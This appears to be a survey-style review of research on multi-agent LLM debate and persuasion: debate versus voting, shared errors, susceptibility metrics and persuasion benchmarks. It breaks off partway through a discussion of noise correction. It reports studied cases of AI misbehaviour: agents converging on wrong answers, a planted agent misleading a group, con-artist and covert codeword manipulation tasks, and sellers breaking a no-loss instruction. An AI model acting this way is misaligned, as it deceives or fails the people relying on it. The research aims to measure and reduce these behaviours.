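Three agents with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 3 / 2 = 1.5 independent voters. The nine LLM judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average ρ of 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would probably not all have been wrong on any item. Adding judges helps little because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, as *Think More or Read More?* (2026) points out. At this correlation, even a thousand judges would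 be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

The formula is exact only if every pair of agents has the same ρ, and it doesn't determine how accurate the majority is. The majority of three agents with p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5 could be right anywhere from 59.5% to 80.5% of the time, depending on whether a lone dissenter tends to be right or wrong. The formula's result describes how much the agents' errors overlap, so researchers need to report accuracy as well.

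### What changes an agent's answer in MAD Bench

Models can share errors before they exchange any messages. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAD Bench (short for "multi-agent debate") to measure what communication adds. Its 2,400 questions are split equally among knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgment, and safety and refusal. The team took 1,790 questions from existing datasets and created 610 with Claude Opus 5. The benchmark has a reference answer for 1,700 questions. This answer may be a fact or an expected behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. The other 700, such as whether legislators should face term limits, have no reference answer and can only be used to measure whether an agent changes its position.

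Batra and colleagues had three copies of the same model answer separately, then read one another's full responses and answer again for three rounds, or for twelve on a subset of 600 questions. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. In the reflection control, the agents had the same number of rounds but did not see one another's responses.

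Batra and colleagues tested when an agent settles on a new answer. They took cases in which an agent had changed its answer, went back to the point after it had read the round's messages but before it had written anything, and forced it to answer immediately. On Qwen, the forced answer matched the agent's eventual answer in 65.4% of the changes during debate and 22.3% of those during reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% on Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% on Gemma. So in many debate turns, the reasoning an agent writes supports a choice it was already likely to make.

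An agent can choose early without being careless, since a sound argument can settle a question immediately. The comparison between debate and reflection is also somewhat uneven. Another agent's answer, visible in the prompt, usually causes a change during debate. Many changes during reflection are probably random, because the models ran at a temperature of 1.0, and random changes can't be predicted from a forced answer.

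The next experiment separated the effect of a peer's reasoning from that of its answer. On Qwen, reading only the answer multiplied the odds of the peer's option over the agent's own by about 1.8, and reading the reasoning without the final answer line did so by about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, reasoning accounted for 69% of the two effects combined on Qwen and 60% on Gemma. These percentages probably overstate the effect of reasoning, because an argument usually makes clear which option it supports even without its last line.

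Agents also gave weight to how a peer was described. Batra and colleagues introduced the peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of the peer's answer by 1.8 on Qwen, 2.4 on Llama and 6.7 on Gemma. Changing the status from ordinary to professor multiplied them by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Preferring a reliable source to a prestigious one is sensible, but the agents could not check the record, which was only a phrase in the prompt.

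### A little more accuracy and many more shared errors

For the group results, Batra and colleagues used questions that had a reference answer and a readable reply from every agent. Wrong unanimity is the share of questions on which all agents agree on an incorrect answer. The effective numbers in the table cover only contested questions, on which the agents' first answers differed. Including the rest would raise ρ even without communication, because every agent gets the easy questions right.

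| After three rounds | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus vote (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Wrong unanimity, debate minus reflection (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Effective voters, reflection | 2.34 | 1.80 | 2.25 |
| Effective voters, debate | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.33 |

Debate raised Qwen's accuracy from 88.0% to 89.2%, while Llama's gain could be due to chance. Llama's rate of unanimous wrong answers was higher under debate (19.2%) than under reflection (11.8%).

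Even the gain of about one point comes from a comparison that favors debate. Batra and colleagues describe the vote as using equal computation, but it counts only the three answers that the agents gave before the discussion. By the token formula in *PACE*, one round of separate answers and three rounds of debate use about as many tokens as 21 independent answers if half of an answer's tokens are generated text, so a vote among 21 answers might have erased the gain.

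After twelve rounds, the three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters (ρ between 0.90 and 0.97), while the reflecting agents were still equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. By then, 94 to 99% of the debating groups that started divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups.

An effective number close to one means that once we know one agent's final answer, learning that the other two share it tells us almost nothing more. It doesn't show that the discussion made the answers worse. Agents that always end up agreeing are right or wrong together, so the number would fall to one even if the discussion had corrected most of their mistakes.

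Batra and colleagues also found that when the first answers split two to one and the group became unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83% of cases, depending on the model. When the initial majority was wrong, debate ended in unanimous agreement on that wrong answer 76% of the time on both Qwen and Llama. Under reflection, this happened 54% of the time on Qwen and 43% on Llama.

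Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a wider gap with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. After debate, all five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. The independent agents had no extra turns, so some of the rise may have come from reconsidering the question rather than from debate.

### Voting explains most of debate's gains

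The small gain in accuracy fits the results from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed. In tests of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven benchmarks, a vote among five agents' first answers beat debate on average, and longer debates did worse with both models.

On Qwen, the whole gap between the vote and debate comes from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods were level on average. On Llama, the vote was ahead on five of the seven benchmarks.

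Choi and colleagues offer a theory of why discussion adds so little. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight and picks answers in proportion to the weights. After reading its peers, it adds one to an answer's weight for every peer that gave it. Suppose an agent has a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so that it is right with probability 0.7. It then reads five answers from agents with the same weights. On average 3.5 of these are right, and its expected probability of being right becomes

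(7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5) = 0.7

Some debates move agents towards the truth and others move them away from it, but the average stays the same. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Consistent with this, the agents' measured accuracy barely changed from round to round.

The theorem assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with another 2025 theory, in which agents reason about a hidden concept behind the answers and debate can improve on the initial vote under certain conditions. Which theory applies depends on whether agents can tell a good argument from a bad one.

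Later comparisons with votes among more answers mostly agree with Choi and colleagues. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open models, comparing three agents debating for three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers. Debate scored 91.2% on school mathematics problems and 76.5% on academic questions, compared with 91.0% and 76.8% for the vote. The vote scored 2.3 points higher on commonsense questions. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, and nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange.

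In the first analysis, debate scored 1.8 points below the vote because long transcripts had overflowed the context window without producing an error message. After this was corrected, debate matched the vote. Other published results in which debate lost may contain the same error.

### Protocols that protect the right answer

Defenders of debate can reply that these experiments test a crude procedure, and Choi and colleagues found much room to improve it. Qwen's average rose above 82% when they prevented agents from abandoning a correct answer. This requires the answer key, so they also tried two rules that a working system could use. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority, and in the other, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Each rule raised two-round debate from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below the plain vote's 76.9%.

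Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, make the most detailed case for debate. They start from the questions on which at least one agent has the right answer but the majority is wrong, and call the share of such questions H, the recoverable headroom. The gain of debate over a vote is then

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

where R is the proportion of the headroom that debate recovers. N is the share of questions on which no agent starts with the right answer, and I is the proportion of these that debate gets right anyway. V is the share that the vote gets right, and L is the proportion of these that debate spoils. Debate beats a vote only if it recovers more answers than it spoils.

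To increase the headroom, Zhao and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights to make many slightly different copies, then chose four that tended to get different questions right. On Qwen3-4B, this team averaged 76.2% across eight tests, ordinary debate 74.8% and a vote among 20 answers 71.6%. On OLMo 3 7B, the scores were 61.5%, 60.1% and 58.2%, in the same order. Debate's lead over the vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because 20 debate answers take more compute than 20 independent ones. On Qwen, most of ordinary debate's lead also came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which the vote scored only 30%. Without that set, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

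Zhao and colleagues' better evidence comes from testing whether agents can judge arguments. They took correct and incorrect reasoning from earlier debates, matched the pairs for length and removed every mention of an answer. For both models and both question sets, the correct reasoning moved agents further towards the right answer. These agents therefore did more than count votes, contrary to the martingale theorem's assumption.

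But discussion also led agents to abandon some right answers. In one experiment with Qwen, at least one agent had the right answer to 84.0% of questions at the start, while the vote was right on 72.3%. After five rounds of debate, the group was right on 76.3%, which closed about a third of that gap. No agent still had the right answer to any of the other questions.

Letting a model overrule the majority after a debate is risky. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), according to a later paper by Yang Shu, an LLM that read the whole transcript was right in only 42.7% of the cases where it overturned the group. The figure was 81.2% for a classifier trained to intervene rarely.

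### Stronger models and mixed teams

Stronger models may also judge arguments better. *L-MAD* (2026) reports that, in legal reasoning with models of 30 billion parameters or more, having agents negotiate a shared conclusion generally worked better than voting, while voting was clearly better with 8-billion-parameter models. With Qwen2.5 32B, however, Choi and colleagues found that voting matched or slightly beat debate on both benchmarks they tried. Criticism may improve answers to legal questions more than answers to school mathematics problems, on which a vote among five copies of Qwen2.5 32B already scored 94%.

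A stronger model may also make the debate unnecessary. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which debate beat voting by 1.3 points at equal running time, a difference within the margin of uncertainty. A single answer from a 70-billion-parameter model there beat every arrangement of the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. The models in all these comparisons are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so it is still unknown whether debate among the best models beats a vote.

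Mixing different models should reduce ρ, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues compared debate in 80 teams of three different models with voting among nine answers from the same models. Debate scored 1.04 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). The mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents, but voting benefited at least as much from the differences between models.

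Other results with small models point the same way. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed teams of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters only occasionally beat the best team of identical models. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), pairing Qwen2.5 7B with Llama 3.1 8B cut accuracy on hard mathematics problems to 33.7%, from 58.8% for Qwen alone, and the two models gave way to each other about as often as identical models did. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a mixed team did better, scoring 54.04% on a science test against 52.53% for a simple vote. That is a difference of three questions if the test was the usual set of 198, as the percentages suggest.

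Voting compares less well with debate when answers can't be counted. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), debates between different models scored 85.6 for quality on one writing task, compared with 79.2 for voting, but debate made the results less varied.

### When one agent can check another's work

Debate has a better chance on tasks where an agent can test a claim instead of weighing it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a simple model to show why. Suppose each round corrects a fixed proportion a of the wrong answers and spoils a proportion b of the right ones. Accuracy then moves towards

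p* = a / (a + b)

If debate corrects 30% of wrong answers (a) and makes 10% of right answers wrong (b), the accuracy at which these changes balance (p*) is 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy improve, and agents that start at 85% get worse. A reliable check, such as running a program's tests, lets agents reject bad changes, which brings b close to zero and p* close to 100%.

Direct evidence for this is still limited. In an exploratory test on 80 Python problems with such a check, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debate scored 8.7 points higher than a version in which agents received messages about other problems, but the confidence interval ran from −1.3 to 18.8. Mathematical guarantees also exist for formal debates, in which two opponents argue before a judge who can check individual steps. *TRACE* (2026) stresses that these guarantees assume optimal play and a specified kind of judge,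 and don't extend to ordinary discussion among LLM agents.

The order of checking and discussion matters too. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models, each from a different provider, to judge whether programs were correct. The models judged alone first, then in three rounds in which they saw one another's verdicts and short extracts of the reasoning. Of 600 programs, 291 had readable verdicts in every round. On these, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of discussion, while the majority's accuracy went from 91.8% to 92.4%.

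Most of the rise in agreement came from judges reconsidering on their own rather than from reading messages. On 280 of the programs, asking each judge to look again without input from its peers raised unanimity from 43.2% to 83.6%, about four-fifths of the rise under full debate. In MAD Bench, however, most divided groups stayed divided under reflection. How much agreement comes from communication depends on the task and the prompt.

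Before the discussion, at least one judge dissented on 16 of the majority's 24 errors. By the third round, all 22 remaining errors were unanimous. Shu concludes that debate removed a useful warning. Dissent was a weak warning in this set, since the judges were divided on about 60% of all the programs. But the 291 programs in the set were easier than average, because unreadable verdicts were most common on disputed programs. Among all 600 programs, four-to-three majorities were right 65.3% of the time, and larger majorities were right 85.5% of the time.

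Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. Before the debate, this corrected the majority in 8 of 2,037 substitutions and never made it worse, but after one round it changed nothing. The eight corrections involve only two programs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The benefit disappeared because one vote in seven can change only a four-to-three result, and the number of those fell from ten to two after the first round and then to zero. Shu therefore recommends running this check before the agents read one another's verdicts or take a second look.

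## How persuasion between two agents is measured

According to *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), persuasion tests usually involve two parties, a speaker that argues for a position and a listener that may adopt it. This is simpler than a group debate, where each agent reads several messages at once and it is hard to tell which message changed its answer.

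### What counts as persuasion

Social scientists usually define persuasion as a change in someone's beliefs or attitudes. It is unclear whether language models have either, so *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion by what the models write. Persuasion succeeds if the listener switches from a different answer to the speaker's answer after reading the speaker's message.

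Taken alone, this definition also covers cases that most people wouldn't call persuasion. In the contract review, Agent A might change its conclusion because Agent C gave it new information, such as the text of Schedule 2. If the lead agent orders Agent B to leave the schedule out, Agent B may obey without hearing any argument. Agent A might also wear Agent B down by repeating its claim every round until Agent B stops objecting. In persuasion proper, an argument changes how the listener judges material it already has, as when Agent B accepted Agent A's account of Schedule 2.

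A test can separate these by giving both agents the same material, giving the speaker no authority, and comparing the effect of the speaker's arguments with the effect of simply repeating the answer. Few tests do all three. Many persuasive messages cite statistics or experts, and a listener without a search tool can't check whether they are real.

### Speakers and listeners

Persuasiveness is how much an agent changes other agents' answers on average, and susceptibility is how much they change its answers. A score from one pair of models mixes the two. If model A changes model B's answer on 70% of questions, A may argue well or B may give way to anyone. If model C also changes B's answer 70% of the time, but A changes C's only 20% of the time, B's susceptibility is the more likely explanation.

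Researchers test every pair of models with each model as speaker and as listener, then average each model's scores in each role. These averages depend on which models took part and may not predict how a particular pair behaves.

### The influence score

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) used this design to study a single exchange. They tested seven open models: Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B) and gpt-oss-20b. In three tasks, the models decided whether a statement was positive or negative, whether a comment was sarcastic, and whether the answer to a general-knowledge question was yes or no.

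In the first round, each model labelled every text ten times on its own, with a short explanation each time. In the second round, the listener saw one of its own labels and explanations beside those of a peer that had chosen the opposite label. It then chose again, also ten times. For a label y, the shift is

shift(y) = P(y after reading a peer that chose y) − P(y alone)

where each probability is the share of the ten runs that gave y. The influence score for a text adds the positive shifts towards the two labels.

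Suppose the text is "Oh good, another meeting". Alone, the listener calls it sarcastic in eight of ten runs and literal in the other two. In one test, the listener sees its own "sarcastic" answer and a peer's argument for "literal", and answers "literal" in seven of ten runs, a shift of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. In the opposite test, it sees its own "literal" answer and a peer's argument for "sarcastic", and answers "sarcastic" in nine of ten runs, a shift of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The influence score is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 out of a possible 1.

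If the listener had answered "sarcastic" in only six runs of the opposite test, the shift would have been −0.2. Negative shifts go into a separate backfiring score. When one agent always gives the same label, Laustsen and colleagues can test only one direction, and they rescale the score where necessary so that its maximum remains 1.

The table gives the scores of the largest model from each family as a listener. The first figure in each cell is the average score with the three other models as speakers, and the second is the score with a copy of the listener as the speaker.

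| Listener | Sarcasm | General knowledge | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.86 / 0.97 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.69 / 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 / 0.67 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.65 / 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.39 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.46 / 0.54 |

Across these models and tasks, the standard deviation was 0.19 for susceptibility and 0.10 for persuasiveness, so the outcome depended more on the listener than on the speaker. This result comes from only four models, and without Gemma as a listener the standard deviation for susceptibility would fall to about 0.13. But other studies found a similar pattern. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), which used moral dilemmas and older models, found susceptibility "far more variable" than the ability to persuade. Zhao and colleagues found that weaker listeners gave way more often,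 while replacing the speaker with a stronger model made little difference.

Larger models were not reliably more persuasive. When Laustsen and colleagues paired large and small models from the same family, the small Gemma and Llama models matched or exceeded the influence of the large ones, but the small Qwen model had little influence on the large one.

Scores for a model paired with a copy of itself are hard to compare with scores for different models. Copies can disagree only on texts that the model labels inconsistently, whereas different models can also disagree on texts that each labels consistently. The drop in gpt-oss-20b's score on sarcasm, from 0.67 with a copy to 0.14 with other models, may therefore be partly due to the difference in texts.

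### Consistent models that are easy to move

Models that more consistently gave the same answer across repeated runs tended to be more susceptible to persuasion, with a rank correlation of 0.61 across the 12 combinations of model and task. Gemma 3 27B gave the same label in all ten runs for about 98% of the sarcasm texts, yet it was the most susceptible listener.

A model can repeat an answer without having good grounds for it. Gemma gave one particular label every time to 92% of the sarcasm texts, although the two labels were about equally common in the data. It seems to have had a default answer, which it easily gave up after a peer's message.

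Listeners moved away from their peer's view in about 15% of cases on sarcasm, 12% on general knowledge and 7% on sentiment. The effect was strongest in Qwen2.5 72B. When Llama was the speaker on sarcasm, Qwen had an influence score of only 0.13 and a backfiring score of −0.58.

This may happen because the second-round prompt includes the listener's own earlier answer, which a model may simply repeat, rather than because the model is reacting against the peer. When Laustsen and colleagues removed that answer, Qwen's influence score rose to 0.76 and its backfiring score shrank to −0.03, while Llama's scores barely changed. Susceptibility therefore depends partly on the harness, and a developer can change it by choosing what the agent sees of its own past work.

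The study also has no reflection control. Listeners almost never changed their answer when the peer agreed with them, but this doesn't show how often they would have changed it with no message. A high score doesn't mean the listener was misled, since reading a peer's message mostly improved sarcasm labelling, though it generally worsened sentiment labelling.

### Stance before and after a conversation

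Many disputes are about how much to support something, and they take more than one message. In *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), the listener rates its agreement with a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support), before and after the speaker argues for it. The speaker argues for the claim whatever its own view, in either one message or up to four. The claims include 961 matters of opinion, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions.

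If the rating goes from s₀ to s₁, the normalised change is

(s₁ − s₀) / (5 − s₀) if it rises, and (s₁ − s₀) / (s₀ − 1) if it falls

so that 1 means a move all the way to full support and −1 a move to full opposition. A listener that goes from 2 to 4 scores 2/3, and one that goes from 4 to 5 scores 1. The formula measures how much of the available distance the speaker covered, so firming up an ally can count for more than winning over an opponent.

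GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were about equally persuasive, and both were about 30% more persuasive than Claude 3 Haiku. The models' ranking by persuasiveness was similar for opinions and falsehoods, but their ranking by how easily they were persuaded changed. GPT-4o resisted falsehoods much better than Llama did, yet it was easier to persuade than GPT-4o-mini in long conversations about opinions.

The method depends on the models rating their own positions. Human annotators who read 125 conversations put the listener in the same category (for, against or neutral) as its own rating did 76% of the time. When Bozdag and colleagues asked for the starting ratings five more times, the original rating matched the most common one in 57 to 75% of cases for four models, but in only 16% for Llama 3.1 8B. A listener whose rating changes from 4 to 5 by chance gets the maximum score.

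Listeners' agreement with false claims often rose during the conversation and then dropped at the final question. Bozdag and colleagues attribute this to strong listeners persuading weak speakers to abandon the claim, after which the listeners reported agreement with the speakers' new position. The final question reveals this because it asks about the original claim in fixed words.

### Why a model should sometimes give way

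*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduced DuET-PD, which tests how well a model resists bad arguments and accepts good ones. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. It then receives three messages arguing for a plausible wrong answer if it was right, or for the correct answer if it was wrong. After each message, the software asks the question again but leaves this check out of the conversation. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the messages in advance, so every model faces the same persuader and differences between models reflect only their susceptibility.

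The questions test either academic knowledge or whether the model chooses a safe response. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that the model abandoned (misled) and the percentage of wrong answers that it fixed (corrected) after three messages.

| Model | Knowledge: misled | Knowledge: corrected | Safety: misled | Safety: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1 | 85.3 | 12.5 | 26.3 |
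| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 96.4 | 24.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to resist | 6.6 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on both | 73.5 | 89.4 | 14.0 | 70.3 |

Tan and colleagues write that GPT-4o kept its correct position in only 27.32% of cases on the knowledge questions, but this is a share of all the questions, including those it got wrong at the start. Of the questions it first answered correctly, it kept its answer on 48.9%.

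A model that never changed its answer would score 0 in every column, and one that always gave way would score 100. Neither would be judging the arguments, and the difference between the corrected and misled rates would be zero for both. On knowledge, the difference is 34 points for GPT-4o and 2 for the original Llama.

The last two rows show the effect of training that rewards only resistance. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on pairs of better and worse replies. When all the persuasion examples rewarded refusing to be misled, the model almost stopped accepting corrections on safety questions. When half of them rewarded accepting a valid correction, it resisted most misleading messages and still accepted 70% of corrections. A benchmark that reported only accuracy after misleading messages would rank the version trained only to resist higher, since it scored 89.4% on safety against 76.5%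 for the other.

A model that rarely changes its verdicts is not necessarily more accurate. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, Grok-4.20 revised only 1.3% of its verdicts, though it was among the least accurate of the three models. Qwen-VL, another of the models, still cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing its own verdicts.

The difference between the two rates is also an imperfect measure because the rates come from different questions. A model is probably less sure of the answers it gets wrong, and would give those up more readily even if it ignored the quality of the argument. A stricter test would use questions the model got wrong and present it with arguments for the right answer in some runs and for a different wrong answer in others.

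DuET-PD includes a check for mere assertion, in which the speaker only repeats its answer. With the seven small open models, repetition overturned 76% of right answers, slightly more than messages citing evidence (74%). Much of the apparent persuasion of small models therefore requires no argument. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, evidence overturned 41% of right answers and repetition 32%.

### Written reasoning and sheer length

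Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Zhao and colleagues tested how this affects persuasion, using models whose reasoning could be switched on or off, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B. On factual questions, showing the speaker's reasoning to the listener raised the persuasion rate by 21 percentage points on average. When the speaker reasoned but the listener did not see the reasoning, the effect ranged from a fall of 8.7 points to a rise of 1.7.

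Listeners that reasoned were harder to mislead than those that did not. Their persuasion rate was 3.4 points lower when the speaker kept its reasoning private and 10.4 points lower when the speaker shared its reasoning. In the 2026 version of their study, Bozdag and colleagues likewise report that o4-mini, a reasoning model, was both persuasive as a speaker and hard to persuade as a listener.

Better arguments do not explain most of the speaker's advantage. Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length and measured how often the listener gave way:

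| Text added to the speaker's message | Persuasion rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3 |
| The speaker's own reasoning | 65.8 |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3 |
| Random tokens | 61.6 |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9 |

Padding alone produced about four-fifths of the gain. Content still mattered, since adding a different model's reasoning about the same question cut the rate to 32.4%, perhaps because that reasoning clashed with the speaker's conclusion. Length may also have mattered when Laustsen and colleagues swapped the explanations of gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B. Both models gave more weight to gpt-oss-20b's explanations, which averaged 23 words, than to Llama's, which averaged 7.

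### One misleading member of a group

A persuasive agent that is wrong can affect a whole debate. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2026) put one agent into a group to argue confidently and coherently for wrong answers. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40%, and agreement on wrong answers rose by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help, and neither did simple warnings in the prompt. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) had found much the same about adding agents and rounds.

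A fall in accuracy is not a pure measure of persuasion, because a misleading member also takes up a vote. Suppose five independent agents are each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Their majority is right 83.7% of the time. If one of them always votes for the wrong answer and says nothing, three of the other four must be right, and the majority's accuracy drops to

4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ = 0.652

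or 65.2%. That is a loss of 18.5 points without a word of argument. To measure persuasion, an experimenter would compare the misleading speaker with a silent agent that casts the same votes.

### Bargaining as a measure of outcomes

A negotiation ends in a price, so researchers don't need to ask the agents for their opinions. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five models that were already old by then. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings. The seller had a secret minimum price and the buyer a secret maximum. They had up to ten rounds, and the software recorded binding offers separately from messages.

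If the seller's minimum is $60 and the buyer's maximum is $100, a deal creates a surplus of $40. At a price of $90, the seller gets $30 of that surplus and the buyer gets $10, so their surplus shares are 75% and 25%. The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. Both measures are necessary because an agent could get a large surplus share in a few deals by walking away from the rest.

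OpenAI's o3 did best on both. It took 47.2% of the surplus as a buyer and 77.0% as a seller, and closed more than 95% of possible deals in either role. As a seller, it opened at three times its minimum price on average and then made concessions, while the others opened at about twice theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had the lowest share of the surplus (24.3%) and the lowest deal rate (86.4%). Five models are too few to prove that high opening offers caused o3's success.

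Results again depended on the opponent. As a seller, o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% from a copy of itself. In a third of the listings, no price suited both sides. The prompts forbade deals at a loss, but when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. With any other buyer, sellers accepted a loss in at most 0.4% of these cases on average, so o3's behavior seems to have contributed.

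Surplus share measures bargaining rather than persuasion. A price can move because of a good argument, a high first offer, patience or a threat to leave, and each offer also reveals something about the other side's limit. Running the same negotiations with offers but no messages would show how much the messages contribute.

The best style may also depend on who is competing. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that in a contest with more than 180,000 negotiations, "warmer" agents got better results and ruthless agents did not perform best. Participants in that contest designed their own agents, whereas Bergemann and colleagues gave every model the same instructions. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees, varied both the model and the instructions and found that the model affected the outcome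 more.

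## Whether persuasion tests measure one ability

Ranking models by persuasiveness on a leaderboard treats it as one stable ability. If it is, a model that is good at changing opinions should also be good at raising money or winning a debate, and different tests should rank models in roughly the same order. Researchers call such agreement between tests of the same ability convergent validity. Its counterpart, discriminant validity, means that tests of different abilities give distinguishable results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks and found that developers often don't specify clearly what they mean to measure.

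### Comparing two rankings

One test may score models in dollars and another in points of agreement, so researchers compare the order of the models instead of the scores. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation ρ. It is 1 if two tests rank the models identically, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

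where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here is an invented example with five models:

| Model | Rank on Test 1 | Rank on Test 2 | Rank on Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The squared rank differences between Tests 1 and 2 add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Those between Tests 1 and 3 add up to 14, so ρ = 0.3. Five models form ten pairs. Tests 1 and 2 put eight of those pairs in the same order, while Tests 1 and 3 do so for only six. Two random rankings would match on five pairs on average.

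### Nine tests on the same fifteen models

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reports the results of running nine published tests on fifteen models, from Mistral 7B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1-mini was the listener in every test that needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge. In three of the original studies, each model had argued with a copy of itself, so the scores mixed how persuasive a model was with how easily it was persuaded.

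The table's last column shows how closely each test's ranking follows general capability, which the researchers measured with one benchmark for knowledge and reasoning and another for following instructions.

| Test | What the model must do | Type | ρ with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about a social or political issue | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Rational | 0.65 |
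| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a secret codeword without noticing | Manipulation | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and get the listener to donate money | Manipulation | −0.04 |
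| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Manipulation | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a three-agent debate | Manipulation | Left out as unreliable |

Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight reliable tests, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.50), and the highest was 0.73. Researchers often expect a correlation of at least 0.7 between two measures of the same thing.

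Much of this weak agreement came from the smallest models, which most tests ranked near the bottom. The average correlation between tests was 0.00 among the five strongest models, compared with 0.35 among the other ten. Five models is a small sample, and a different five might give another figure. But developers and regulators worry most about the strongest models, and the ranking of those models could depend on which test is used.

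### Disagreement or noise

Two tests of the same ability can rank models differently if each has too few items. To check for this, Dementaviciute and colleagues randomly split each test's items in half, scored the models on each half, and measured how well the two sets of scores matched. Adjusting this result for the shorter length of a half gives the test's reliability, where 1 means no noise. Eight tests had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. Mislead Debate's was lower, at 0.74, largely because a 512-token limit cut messages short.

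Noise pulls a correlation towards zero, and a standard formula estimates what it would be without noise:

corrected ρ = ρ / √(r₁ × r₂)

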